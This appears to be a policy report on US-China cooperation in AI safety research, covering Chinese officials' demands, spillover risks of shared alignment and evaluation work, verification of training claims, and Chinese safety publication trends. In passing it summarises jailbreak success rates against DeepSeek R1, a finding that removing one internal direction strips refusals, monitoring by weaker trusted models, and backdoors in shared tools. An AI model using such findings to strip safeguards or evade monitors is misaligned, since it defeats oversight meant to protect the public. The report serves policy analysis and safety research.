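The help a Western partner could most easily give would mainly benefit academics. Chinese companies would gain more from computing power and access to American models, but no partner is likely to provide either. The sceptics' claim that the offer is worth little therefore seems mostly right for companies but mostly wrong for academics.

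### What Chinese officials asked for instead

When Chinese officials have had chances to ask for joint research, they have mostly asked for other things. Singer says that the Americans brought technical experts to the Geneva talks of May 2024 to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reports that China's Foreign Ministry said afterwards that the Chinese side had expressed "a stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure.

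China sent more than diplomats, though. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists the ministries of science and of industry, the main economic planning agency and the internet regulator alongside two foreign-affairs bodies. It doesn't name the people who attended, so Singer may still be right about who came and what they wanted. The American delegation included the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls, so Geneva was a natural place for China to complain about them.

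The Geneva talks are also poor evidence that China turned down joint research, because the United States did not offer any. An American official said beforehand that the talks would be an exchange of views on technical risks without "any particular deliverables", according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* reports that US officials ruled out technical collaboration as an outcome. A month later, China-US Focus predicted that US officials would keep resisting joint technical projects.

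The evidence from 2026 is better for the sceptics. At the Shanghai conference, Graylin and colleagues heard that tariffs had receded as a concern and that the main grievances were now export controls and entity listings. A company on the US Entity List cannot buy controlled American technology without a licence. They ranked what their Chinese contacts wanted from the United States by how often and how strongly people raised it:

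1. Removal of Chinese firms from sanctions, export-control and risk lists. Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying for this, while Huawei had accepted its own listing as permanent.
2. Access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips.
3. Joint investment in AI infrastructure, both in the United States and in developing countries.
4. Restraint by both sides on aggressive competitive practices, including those of Chinese exporters.

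Joint safety research is not on the list. Mark Beall, a former head of AI strategy at the Pentagon, heard similar complaints in Beijing that spring. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), he writes that party advisers, laboratory directors and security strategists complained about export controls, then limits on remote computing, then entity listings. Beall wants tighter controls and takes the complaints as a sign that American policy is working, so he had a reason to notice them. But Graylin, who thinks further tightening would bring diminishing returns, reported much the same complaints.

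Washington can earn goodwill in this area without signing an agreement. In June Reuters reported that the US government had held off blacklisting the developer DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other firms. Chinese experts called the news "a positive signal", according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026).

The reply is that people ask a visiting American for things that Washington controls. Alibaba is on a blacklist and wants to be taken off it. A Tsinghua professor who wants better tests for deceptive models has no particular reason to bring up TSMC. After their complaints, Beall's contacts also asked for more talk about managing risk. Several of the people Graylin and colleagues met supported, unprompted, an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They weren't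 asking for joint research, but somebody would have to develop tests for such a standard, and both countries would have to trust them.

Singer and Sheehan oppose easing chip controls in return for Chinese safety measures. If Washington agrees with them, joint research is one of the few things it could still offer. That makes joint research a convenient offer for Americans but no more attractive to China.

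### The suspicion that safety is a way to slow China down

Some Chinese commentators think Western talk of AI safety is meant to keep China behind. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He wrote that pacing AI globally would require cooperation with China, but also that the United States should slow China's progress and keep its restrictions on advanced chips. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance (quoted in Lim, 2026, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*). The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to ABC News. The suspicion is hard to dismiss as paranoia, because Amodei had openly said he wanted China to advance more slowly.

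The suspicion extends to historical examples that Americans find reassuring. Beall writes in Townhall that he reminded a Chinese counterpart how slowly Washington and Moscow had learned to coordinate on nuclear weapons after the Cuban crisis of 1962. The counterpart replied that things had turned out badly for the Soviets. Someone who sees the Cold War this way may not be won over by comparisons between IDAIS and Pugwash.

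Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, set out conditions for talks in August. The United States would first have to prove that its AI companies faced the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Another condition was that the participants agree on a line between "genuine security threats" and "mere technological competition".

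An offer of joint research would confirm the suspicion if it came with a cap on Chinese training runs, if Americans chose all the topics, or if they asked to examine an unreleased Chinese model without showing one of their own. Timing matters too. The Commerce Department announced its November chip rules the day before Trump was due to arrive in Shenzhen, which is just what Xiao Qian had asked both sides to avoid.

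The same offer could weaken the suspicion if it clearly slowed nobody down. Two teams could write one test for biological misuse and run it on both American and Chinese models, which would partly meet Yuyuantantian's demand for equal rules. Chinese co-authors would also help decide what counted as a dangerous result, which they could not do by reading a finished paper. At least for that test, they would help draw the line between a real threat and ordinary competition.

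The subject of the joint research may matter as much as its terms. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese regulators still cared mainly about information security and political content, and that most companies treated safety as a compliance matter. The researchers expect proposals about loss of control to fare badly and think work against cyber, biological and chemical misuse has better prospects. They may underestimate how quickly Chinese views are changing. Sheehan and Singer report that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the standards committee TC260 released in September 2025, lists human control first among its principles for trustworthy AI. Even so, officials in Beijing seem less likely to associate a slowdown in AI development with a project on terrorist misuse than with one on loss of control.

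Chinese opinion also varies more than the Foreign Ministry's remarks suggest. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that when Amodei published an earlier essay on AI risks in January, the influential WeChat account AI Era gave its readers a faithful and engaged summary. The cooler response in September was probably due in part to his proposals about China, although a technology outlet and a foreign ministry were likely to read him differently anyway.

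Some officials sound friendlier too. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, told *Newsweek* that AI could become a "new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation" and that the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes", according to *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026). Ambassadors are expected to say such things, but calling for "brakes" would be odd if his government thought all safety talk was a trick.

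Trump's position also makes it harder to argue that AI safety is an American plot to hold China back. He says regulation would help China overtake the United States, and in November he rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

### Forums that China helps to lead

China has less need of an invitation because it is building its own institutions. In July, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and has no major Western democracy among its members. Lim argues that Beijing wants an equal say in setting AI standards, and joining an American project as a guest would not give it one.

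China's technical work has also grown. OpenCompass, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluation platform, covers hundreds of benchmarks, and Zeng Yi's group in Beijing has a test set that includes catastrophic risks. Graylin and colleagues conclude that Chinese organisations can bring much more to international talks than they could in 2025. These organisations also have more to protect, and in October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

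But a country can want to lead and still want to work with others. Brookings reports that in July, at a UN agency's summit in Geneva, the quasi-governmental research institute CAICT launched an initiative asking organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation capabilities and benchmarking resources. This is about as close as a Chinese official body has come to asking for joint safety research, and CAICT, unlike a professor, has a place in China's standards system. The same month, the planning agency where Huo Fupeng works published an action plan for AI cooperation that includes security governance as one of its eight areas.

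Framework 2.0 also called for a national system of AI safety assessment and, in a few places, for international sharing of information about AI threats. Sheehan and Singer think its main audience was Chinese regulators and companies. If so, its calls for better testing are probably sincere, but its passages on cooperation are weaker evidence of what China wants from foreigners.

Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory can demand early access to models from Alibaba, DeepSeek or other Chinese developers. A foreign partner couldn't give the laboratory that authority, but it could help build tests good enough that regulators might want companies to use them.

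A Western institute that took its tests to CAICT's initiative, or to a neutral host such as Singapore, might get a warmer reception than one that invited Chinese scientists into an American programme. Even if the research were identical, Chinese officials could present the project as something China had helped to found, and some of them would care about that more than about the results.

### When a welcome offer becomes a bargaining chip

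Plenty of people in China would accept joint research if it cost them nothing. It has bargaining value only if the Chinese government or a Chinese company would do something for it that it would not do otherwise. Evidence of that might include:

- Officials asking for joint research without prompting, and ranking it close to the removal of firms from American blacklists.
- A company lending an unreleased model or its best engineers to keep its place in a project.
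- Beijing accepting inspections or a limit on training as a condition of taking part.
- Chinese negotiators giving up another demand when Washington threatens to end a project.

There is no public sign of any of these so far. This is only weak evidence that the offer is worth little to China, because Washington has made no offer for China to respond to. The closest thing to a concession is CnAISDA, which its founders set up partly to join international discussions, according to the Carnegie Endowment, but such a loose network required little of them.

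If Beijing turned down a well-funded project on equal terms, with no conditions and a subject of its own choosing, that would show that it does not want joint research, so nobody could expect it to give anything in exchange for it.

Sheehan doubts such a trade would be worth making. He argues that progress on AI safety needs a "genuine and sustained desire" to solve the problem, and that a half-hearted concession to another country won't work. He is writing about chips, but the same problem would arise with joint research. A company that tested its models only to stay in a joint project could test them badly, and its foreign partners might not be able to tell.

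## The case that it would give away too much, and which research escapes that objection

Many people in Washington worry instead that China would take joint research seriously and learn too much from it. They think the United States is safer when its models are well ahead of China's. They therefore see anything that narrows the gap as a loss, even if it also makes Chinese models behave better.

Bessent made this objection after the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, saying that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to AsiaOne. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Even Amodei, who wants slower development, warned that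 Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

*The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026) discusses two of the analysts who want tighter limits on China. Joe Khawam has proposed escalating sanctions against Chinese distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Ryan Fedasiuk has catalogued the national security threats he sees in the spread of Chinese open-weight models.

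None of these people was talking about joint safety research, so one has to infer their view of it from what they say about competition. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes closer to the subject. It proposes that the United States and its allies build advanced models together, and it calls an invitation to China unlikely because the models might be strategically important and carry serious security risks.

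Legislators are divided. Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on guardrails and global standards for frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. But the two countries could adopt common standards without sharing any research.

The objection has some historical support. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) recounts that American joint ventures gave China's technology industry a significant boost. Its main example in AI is Microsoft Research Asia, which Bill Gates set up in 1998. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. The benefits went both ways, though. In 2015 a team at the laboratory introduced deep residual networks,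 a design that made much deeper neural networks practical, and developers everywhere adopted it.

Bessent's remark also doesn't specify why Chinese models are dangerous. American help could make the danger worse if it comes from the models' power, but sharing safeguards would protect Americans if it comes from a lack of safeguards. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, cites US government research on DeepSeek's R1-0528, an open-weight model from 2025. Standard tricks for getting past safeguards drew harmful answers from it 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American models. Later Chinese models may do better, but given these figures, an American might want to help with safeguards but nothing else.

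### The same fear in Beijing

Chinese officials have reason to fear that foreigners would learn too much from them. Chow reports that Jeannette Chu, a former export-control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, warned in July 2026 that without talks Americans could not understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese security official who read that would struggle to see a joint test of a Chinese model as harmless.

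Beijing also tries to keep AI know-how from leaving China. Manus, a start-up founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and that December Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion. According to Sun, the Chinese authorities then barred the co-founders from leaving the country, and on 27 April 2026 ordered the parties to withdraw from the deal. Manus had built its product on American models such as Claude, and Meta had promised to end Manus's operations in China. The order cited only "laws and regulations", but Sun thinks the authorities acted to stop AI capabilities from moving offshore. If they objected to the sale of a company that relied on American models, they would probably also object to a Chinese laboratory showing foreigners the training records of an unreleased model.

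### How safety research can improve the product

The strongest technical reason to worry about joint research is capability spillover, a gain in a model's usefulness or power that comes as a by-product of safety research. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. After its initial training, a language model can continue a piece of text but is not much of an assistant. RLHF makes it one in three steps:

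1. People compare pairs of answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%.
3. Developers adjust the language model until its answers score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

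Researchers concerned about AI safety developed the modern version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, partly because people can often recognise good behaviour that they could not define. The method trains a model to give the kind of answers people prefer, so it can teach the model to refuse to explain how to make a bomb, and also to answer clearly and accurately, which makes it a better product. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of its own 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same method.

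RLHF therefore shows that the objectors' fear is reasonable, but it is a poor example of harm from joint research. OpenAI published the method, and Chinese developers adopted it without needing a partner. *Safe RLHF* (2023), the study Bucknall and colleagues cite on the subject, came from a team at Peking University. The team collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, trained a scoring model on each, and made the language model more helpful while keeping harm below a limit.

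Developers can also use RLHF to train a model to follow any preferences they choose, including a censor's. According to Sun, a public chatbot in China must pass content tests covering 31 listed risks before it can legally operate. An American who helped a Chinese company align its models might therefore help it censor them, and some universities would find that harder to accept than a loss of competitive advantage.

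The security objection also conflicts with the sceptics' claim that the offer is worth little to China. If Chinese researchers could learn everything in a project from published papers, the project wouldn't strengthen China much. A critic can consistently hold both views only if they apply to different projects, or to a project that would teach China little about safety but a lot about something else, such as the weak points of a partner's computers.

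### Four risks in four kinds of research

Bucknall and his 21 co-authors worked out a way to tell the projects apart. They identified four things that could go wrong when rivals cooperate on AI safety:

- The research could advance the global frontier, making everyone's models more powerful, including in harmful ways.
- It could advance the rival in particular, through the results or through the knowledge and equipment that partners share along the way.
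- It could expose sensitive information. To study how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure, for example, researchers need to know where that infrastructure is weak.
- It could give a partner room for sabotage, such as hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

They then rated these risks for four areas in which governments or scientists had already proposed or begun cooperation.

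| Area | Advances the global frontier | Advances the rival in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Gives room for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluation | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

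Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as a company's safety framework or a common definition of an AI incident. They got the lowest risk rating throughout because partners would mostly write down what all of them already knew. Nobody would need access to a model, and the partners could leave out subjects that bear on national security. The paper does identify a political danger, since governments and companies often use standards to advance their own interests. One example is Chinese organisations that promoted favourable standards at the International Telecommunication Union, which China could then enforce on foreign companies. But the paper treats such misuse as the exception.

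Gene editing shows that shared rules can matter even when they contain no secrets. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. China punished him and rewrote its rules. Many of them now match European and North American rules, at least on paper, according to *America and China Can Make AI Safer*.

Verification, unlike evaluation, starts from a claim that somebody has already made. An evaluator might try to find out what data a model learned from, while a verifier would check a developer's claim to have used a particular dataset. Bucknall and colleagues thought that verification work would do little for anyone's capabilities, because confirming how much computing power a company used does not show anyone how to use it better. They made an exception for formal verification, mathematically proving that a system meets a specification, because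 the proof might reveal properties of the system that its developers did not know about. Partners could avoid this by agreeing in advance what to check. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries similarly let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

The paper expresses more concern about the other two risks of verification. The first is that it could reveal sensitive information. Engineers may need to know a lot about a chip to build a checking device into it, and an inspector who counts chips in a data centre may also notice how the owner protects the building. The second is that a partner could hide a flaw in a checking tool and use it to fake compliance later. The paper recommends developing the tool in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws.

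Infrastructure covers the shared computers and software that researchers use for safety work. Much of it is just as useful for ordinary AI development, and a partner could use shared computers for something harmful. The authors expected sharing infrastructure to add little to anyone's capabilities, because so much already exists and partners could see what happened on a shared machine. They worried more about revealing details of existing national systems and about backdoors. They saw little risk of exposing secrets through general testing software such as Inspect, which Britain's AI institute built.

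Evaluation is harder to judge, because elicitation, which means drawing out a model's abilities for a test, can also improve the model. For example, models do better on many tasks when told to "think step by step". Evaluators found this instruction useful, but so did developers, and some put it into their products. A precise test of a dangerous ability would also give anyone trying to build that ability a way to measure their progress.

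The paper rates the risk of exposing sensitive information as moderate because tests for biological, chemical or cyber threats, unlike tests for bias or false statements, can draw on specialist knowledge. It rates the risk of sabotage as low when partners write test questions together and higher when one gives the other access to a model, though it says somebody would probably notice an attack.

They therefore judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluation, though they did not advise against cooperating on the latter two.

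### How far to trust the ratings

The ratings are based on the authors' careful judgement rather than on experiments, and none of the authors gave a Chinese affiliation. The ratings also group very different projects under one label. For example, "evaluation" covers both a shared test for biased answers in Chinese and English and a shared test for virus design.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model showed what Chow calls unprecedented cyberattack capabilities. A test that draws out such capabilities is probably more sensitive now than when it was rated in April 2025.

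A more serious limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that it does not study the benefits of cooperation in each area. A project can be safe because nobody learns anything from it. Protocols come close to this, since partners who write down what they already know teach one another little. They might still agree on useful rules, but a Chinese negotiator would be unlikely to make major concessions for the chance to help write them.

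### Verification as a joint project

Verification research is fairly low-risk, and it benefits from being done jointly because each country has reason to distrust a tool that the other built alone.

If the two countries wanted to confirm how much computing power a company had used to train a model, they could use a method that researchers have proposed. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the data used between them. A checker then picks some of the stretches between copies at random and repeats the training to see whether one copy leads to the next. If the developer has faked a share *f* of the stretches, and the checker repeats *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one fake is about 1 − (1 − f)^k. With 5% of the stretches faked, 60 checks would catch the developer about 95% of the time.

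This assumes that repeating a fake stretch always exposes it, which nobody should take for granted when the developer is trying to cheat. An American and a Chinese team could find out together:

1. They agree on one claim to check, such as the computing power used in a training run.
2. They train a small model on ordinary chips in a third country, so that neither has to open a company's data centre.
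3. One team tries to cheat and the other tries to catch it, and then they swap.
4. They publish the tool and pay outsiders to look for flaws.

If Chinese engineers had spent six months failing to fool the tool, Beijing would have better grounds for trusting it than any American assurance.

The best precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. It was fully joint research, because American and Soviet scientists took their instruments to each other's test sites and measured the force of nuclear explosions there. Bucknall and colleagues note that the experiment helped the two governments make progress on arms control.

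Many problems would remain. Repeating parts of a declared training run would not help find an undeclared one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification and enforcement methods, relies on a single analysis to show that outsiders could detect a site with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It also does not settle how the United States and China would each check that the other was properly enforcing an agreement at home, and it notes that legal and commercial obstacles might matter before technical ones do.

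Secrecy is another difficulty. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that people could misuse verification methods, and that research on these methods could guide evaders. Publishing a tool helps honest outsiders find backdoors, but it also helps cheats. The partners could publish the tool and withhold some of the successful tricks, but both governments would then know them.

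An objector might also ask what there is to verify, since the two countries haven't agreed on any limits on training and Trump opposes global regulation. Supporters would answer that governments are unlikely to accept limits that nobody can check, and that the tools will take years to build. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a plan for reaching it, calls for investment in prototype verification methods before countries formalize their cooperation. That order is sensible, but it means doing the research before anyone knows whether it will be needed, and neither government has shown much interest in doing that.

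### Applying the four risks to alignment

Bucknall and colleagues did not rate alignment research, apart from some work on supervising models. The ratings below are this report's own. They use the same four risks, but add "high" to the scale.

| Research | Advances the global frontier | Advances the rival in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Gives room for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
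| Interpretability, on open-weight models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate |
| Interpretability, on unreleased models | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Oversight, for monitoring models in use | Minimal | Minimal | Moderate | Moderate |
| Oversight, for training stronger models | High | Moderate | Moderate | Minimal |
| General training methods | High | High | Moderate | Moderate |

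Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, requires access to the model's inner workings. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* would exclude work that needs such access because it could reveal proprietary methods. That is a good reason to keep foreigners away from an unreleased model, but it hardly applies to an open-weight one, whose inner workings anyone can already examine. Joint work on Chinese open-weight models would be among the safest alignment projects available, and Chinese researchers might know things about those models that outsiders do not.

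Joint safety research would still carry some risk. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that refusals in a range of open-weight models depended on one simple pattern of internal activity, and that erasing it made the models stop refusing. Finding such weaknesses helps developers fix them, but people can use the same findings to strip safeguards from models that are already public. This risk comes from publishing the result, so it would be no smaller if an American team had worked alone.

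Oversight research studies how people can check the work of a model that knows more than they do. For example, a weaker, trusted model could read everything a stronger one writes and flag anything suspicious. If the weaker model only does this monitoring, it adds nothing to the stronger one's abilities. Bucknall and colleagues thought that cooperating to evaluate such monitoring systems would avoid some of the risks of evaluating models directly. A company would not want a rival to know exactly what its own monitor misses, so partners should build a separate monitor to study.

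The same research becomes much riskier if developers use it for training. RLHF is limited by how well people can judge a model's answers. A method that let people reliably judge advanced mathematics or very long computer programs would let developers train a model to do better at both. Such a method might be one of the most important advances in alignment, which would make it one of the most valuable to a competitor.

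General training methods should be rated the riskiest to share, because the history of RLHF suggests that a better way to make a model follow instructions is also a better way to make it useful. The best methods also depend on training data and practical tricks that companies guard closely. Training a model to refuse a narrow set of dangerous requests adds little to what the model can do, so objectors have less reason to worry about sharing that than about sharing a new way of training models to reason.

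These ratings suggest that some of the alignment work that might do most to keep a very powerful model under control is also among the work rivals would be least willing to share. Joint research can safely cover monitoring and the study of open-weight models, but the objectors are largely right about training methods.

### The locks on nuclear weapons

Supporters of sharing often point out that the United States once helped its main enemy make nuclear weapons safer. In the early 1960s it shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues, who take the example from *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), a study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, say this was possible because both countries clearly gained from preventing an accidental war and because early locks were simple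 enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. Siddiqui and colleagues cite American and Soviet cooperation on nuclear safety as evidence that rivals can work together even in areas of strategic competition.

The comparison works well for some AI safeguards. A filter that sits outside a model and blocks dangerous requests is quite like a lock. Americans would gain if Chinese models refused to help terrorists, just as they gained if a rogue Soviet officer could not fire a missile. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* recommends discussing external safeguards, such as content filters and limits on use, because developers can explain them without revealing how they built the model.

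The comparison with sharing nuclear weapon locks with the Soviet Union works badly for much of alignment research. A lock did not make a bomb more powerful, whereas RLHF made language models much more useful. The basic idea of a lock was also easy to pass on, while an AI safeguard may take skilled engineers months to build and adjust. And the Soviet government controlled its own warheads, so it could keep the locks in place, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

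The story also better supports sharing research than doing it jointly. Washington shared the lock designs because doing so served its own interests, but American and Soviet engineers did not build locks together. An American official who followed this precedent would publish a good safeguard, or send it to Beijing, and ask for nothing in return.

### Whether the safest topics are the ones Chinese researchers want

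Verification best matches Chinese interests. Chinese scientists asked for joint work on it at the IDAIS meeting in Venice, and Dong Ting asked how an outsider could check a model without seeing its weights, which is a verification problem. Protocols also have some appeal, because helping to write an international standard would give China the say it wants in the rules.

Some Chinese scientists also seem to accept the general approach. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, several of them helped steer the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which uses the term "areas of mutual interest" for work that developers can collaborate on with minimal downside risk, and cites Bucknall and colleagues for it.

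But Chinese researchers have probably shown the most practical interest in evaluation, where the risks are higher. The tacit skill a Western partner could best teach them is how to get top performance from a model, which is also what the objectors would least like to share. The partners could avoid much of this conflict by choosing less sensitive subjects, such as how to tell whether a test gives the same result twice.

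Using AI to improve safety, a topic on which the two countries agree strongly, is harder to classify. Some of that work would count as monitoring and some as training, so partners would have to define a project narrowly before anyone could judge its risk.

The objection is strongest for Chinese companies, because a partner that gave them the computing power or model access they most need would directly strengthen a competitor.

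Chinese officials might not agree that verification is safe, either. Bucknall and colleagues considered sensitive information in general, but an inspector counting chips in a Chinese data centre could also learn which ones had arrived in breach of American export controls. Sun notes that US authorities disrupted a $160 million chip-smuggling network in December 2025. A ministry might let professors test a verification tool in Singapore but refuse to allow its use in Shenzhen.

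## What Chinese academics publish and with whom

A research paper takes several people months of work, so publication records are a better measure of how much Chinese scientists care about AI safety than signed statements are. Author lists also give some idea of how often these scientists already work on it with Americans.

### A fast-growing literature

The best counts come from Concordia AI, which tracks Chinese work on frontier safety. It announced the latest edition of its survey of the field in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, on 14 July 2026. The older figures below are from Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). The newer ones are from a news report on the latest edition, EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

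| | 2024 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Papers a month | Nearly 15, averaged over six months | Around 36 in June 2025; 57 in April 2026 |
| Key research groups | 11, mostly at universities | 28, of which 20 at universities |

The figure was only 6 a month in the seven months before the 2024 average begins. The newer figures are for single months, which a conference deadline can inflate, so the exact growth rate is unreliable. But a rise from 15 to 57 is too big to be mostly noise. The Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one paper in ten, a large share for one institution.

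Safety is still a small part of Chinese AI research. In the January to June 2026 newsletter on academic work at Yao's institute at Tsinghua, about three of the 70 pages are on AI safety, compared with thirteen on large models and another thirteen on robots and other AI with a physical body (IIIS, 2026). Yao is one of the Chinese computer scientists most worried about AI, so safety probably gets even less attention at most other institutes.

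### What counts as a frontier safety paper

The 2024 edition explains how Concordia chose its papers. A paper had to pass three tests:

- Chinese authors made a substantial contribution to it.
- It studied a frontier model, which meant either a large general-purpose model or an AI model for scientific research. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were advanced enough at the time, but GPT-3 was not.
- It dealt with safety rather than security. Protecting a model's weights from thieves did not count, and neither did autonomous weapons. Misuse for cyberattacks did, and so did a model's resistance to hostile inputs.

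The second test affects the total most. Concordia acknowledged that it excluded many safety papers about smaller models. This especially reduced the count of interpretability papers, because interpretability researchers often study small models, which are easier to analyze. Concordia found little Chinese interpretability work in its 2024 edition and attributed this partly to the test.

The same rule may exaggerate growth. It excludes papers on hostile inputs to small image classifiers, so a researcher who had studied these for years and switched to large language models in 2025, as much of the field did, would appear in the total only after the switch. Some of the increase since 2024 probably comes from researchers like her rather than from newcomers to safety.

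The count of research groups is even more sensitive to the counting rules. Concordia listed 13 groups in October 2023. In 2024 it required each group to have a senior author on at least three frontier safety papers, and it identified senior authors from the last two or three names on each paper. It dropped five groups, merged two and added four, so the count fell to 11 while the number of papers more than doubled. If the 2026 edition kept the three-paper rule, some of the rise to 28 groups would have come simply from there being more papers.

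It's also unclear which papers count as Chinese. The 2024 list of groups included the American-owned Microsoft Research Asia and a ByteDance team whose US-based staff did its safety research.

### What the papers are about

Alignment was the most common subject in 2024. Researchers at Peking University studied how a weaker model could correct a stronger one, and researchers at Fudan University studied how to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Others worked on watermarks for AI-generated text or on backdoors in AI agents. Tianjin University's OpenEval tested models for power-seeking and self-awareness, both standard worries among Western safety researchers. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's FLAMES was more distinctively Chinese because it tested whether models respected values such as harmony, as well as whether they avoided harm.

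By spring 2026, Concordia's newsletter was highlighting Chinese technical papers on agent security, interpretability and AI for science, in the issue *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. An earlier issue, *AI Safety in China #23*, highlighted work on measuring the risk that agents copy themselves. The scientists at the Beijing IDAIS meeting had listed self-copying as a red line, so at least some Chinese laboratories are now studying a risk their senior colleagues warned about.

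Much of this research is close to Western work. *China-related AI safety and governance*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, makes this point about the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a Peking University alignment group. Shared methods would make a joint project easier to start, but they also suggest Chinese teams can learn a lot without one. Microsoft Research Asia and a Chinese institute tried to improve Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model judges answers against written principles. Researchers at Tsinghua and the company RealAI attacked Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V with doctored images, which they could do as outsiders.

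Foreigners can use Chinese research in the same way. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set from Zeng Yi's group. The researchers ran it on more than twenty leading models and found weaknesses in many areas, especially in agents that act on their own, AI for science and catastrophic risks. They put the test set online, so an American laboratory could run it without contacting them.

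### Who writes with whom

According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries, including on AI safety. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest foreign partner of American safety researchers, and it remained the largest for the rest of the period they studied. But a large majority of safety papers by Americans had no foreign co-author.

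The series ends in 2022 because the data for 2023 and 2024 were incomplete. The United States imposed its main controls on chip exports to China in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The series therefore misses almost all of the later developments that have made cooperation more urgent or more suspect.

No public series seems to cover joint safety papers after 2022. The nearest substitutes are about other things:

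- Joint US-Chinese papers on AI of all kinds had already fallen by 2021, according to a Stanford report described in South China Morning Post's *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war*.
- Across all the sciences, joint work has begun to decline, although papers that Chinese scientists write with Americans are still among the most cited, according to Quincy Institute's *U.S.-China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*.
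- An index for the first quarter of 2026 put collaboration between institutions in different countries at 29.9% for AI papers worldwide, according to Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026). International research is clearly not dead, but this figure doesn't separate out Americans and Chinese.

The number of joint safety papers has probably grown since 2022, because Chinese output has grown so much, while their share of that output has probably shrunk. This is only a guess until somebody counts the papers.

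Chinese academics can also look for co-authors in Europe if working with Americans becomes too difficult. *AI entanglements*, a study by MERICS, a German institute that specialises in China, found nearly 37,000 joint European-Chinese AI papers between 2017 and 2022.

### What co-authorship can't show

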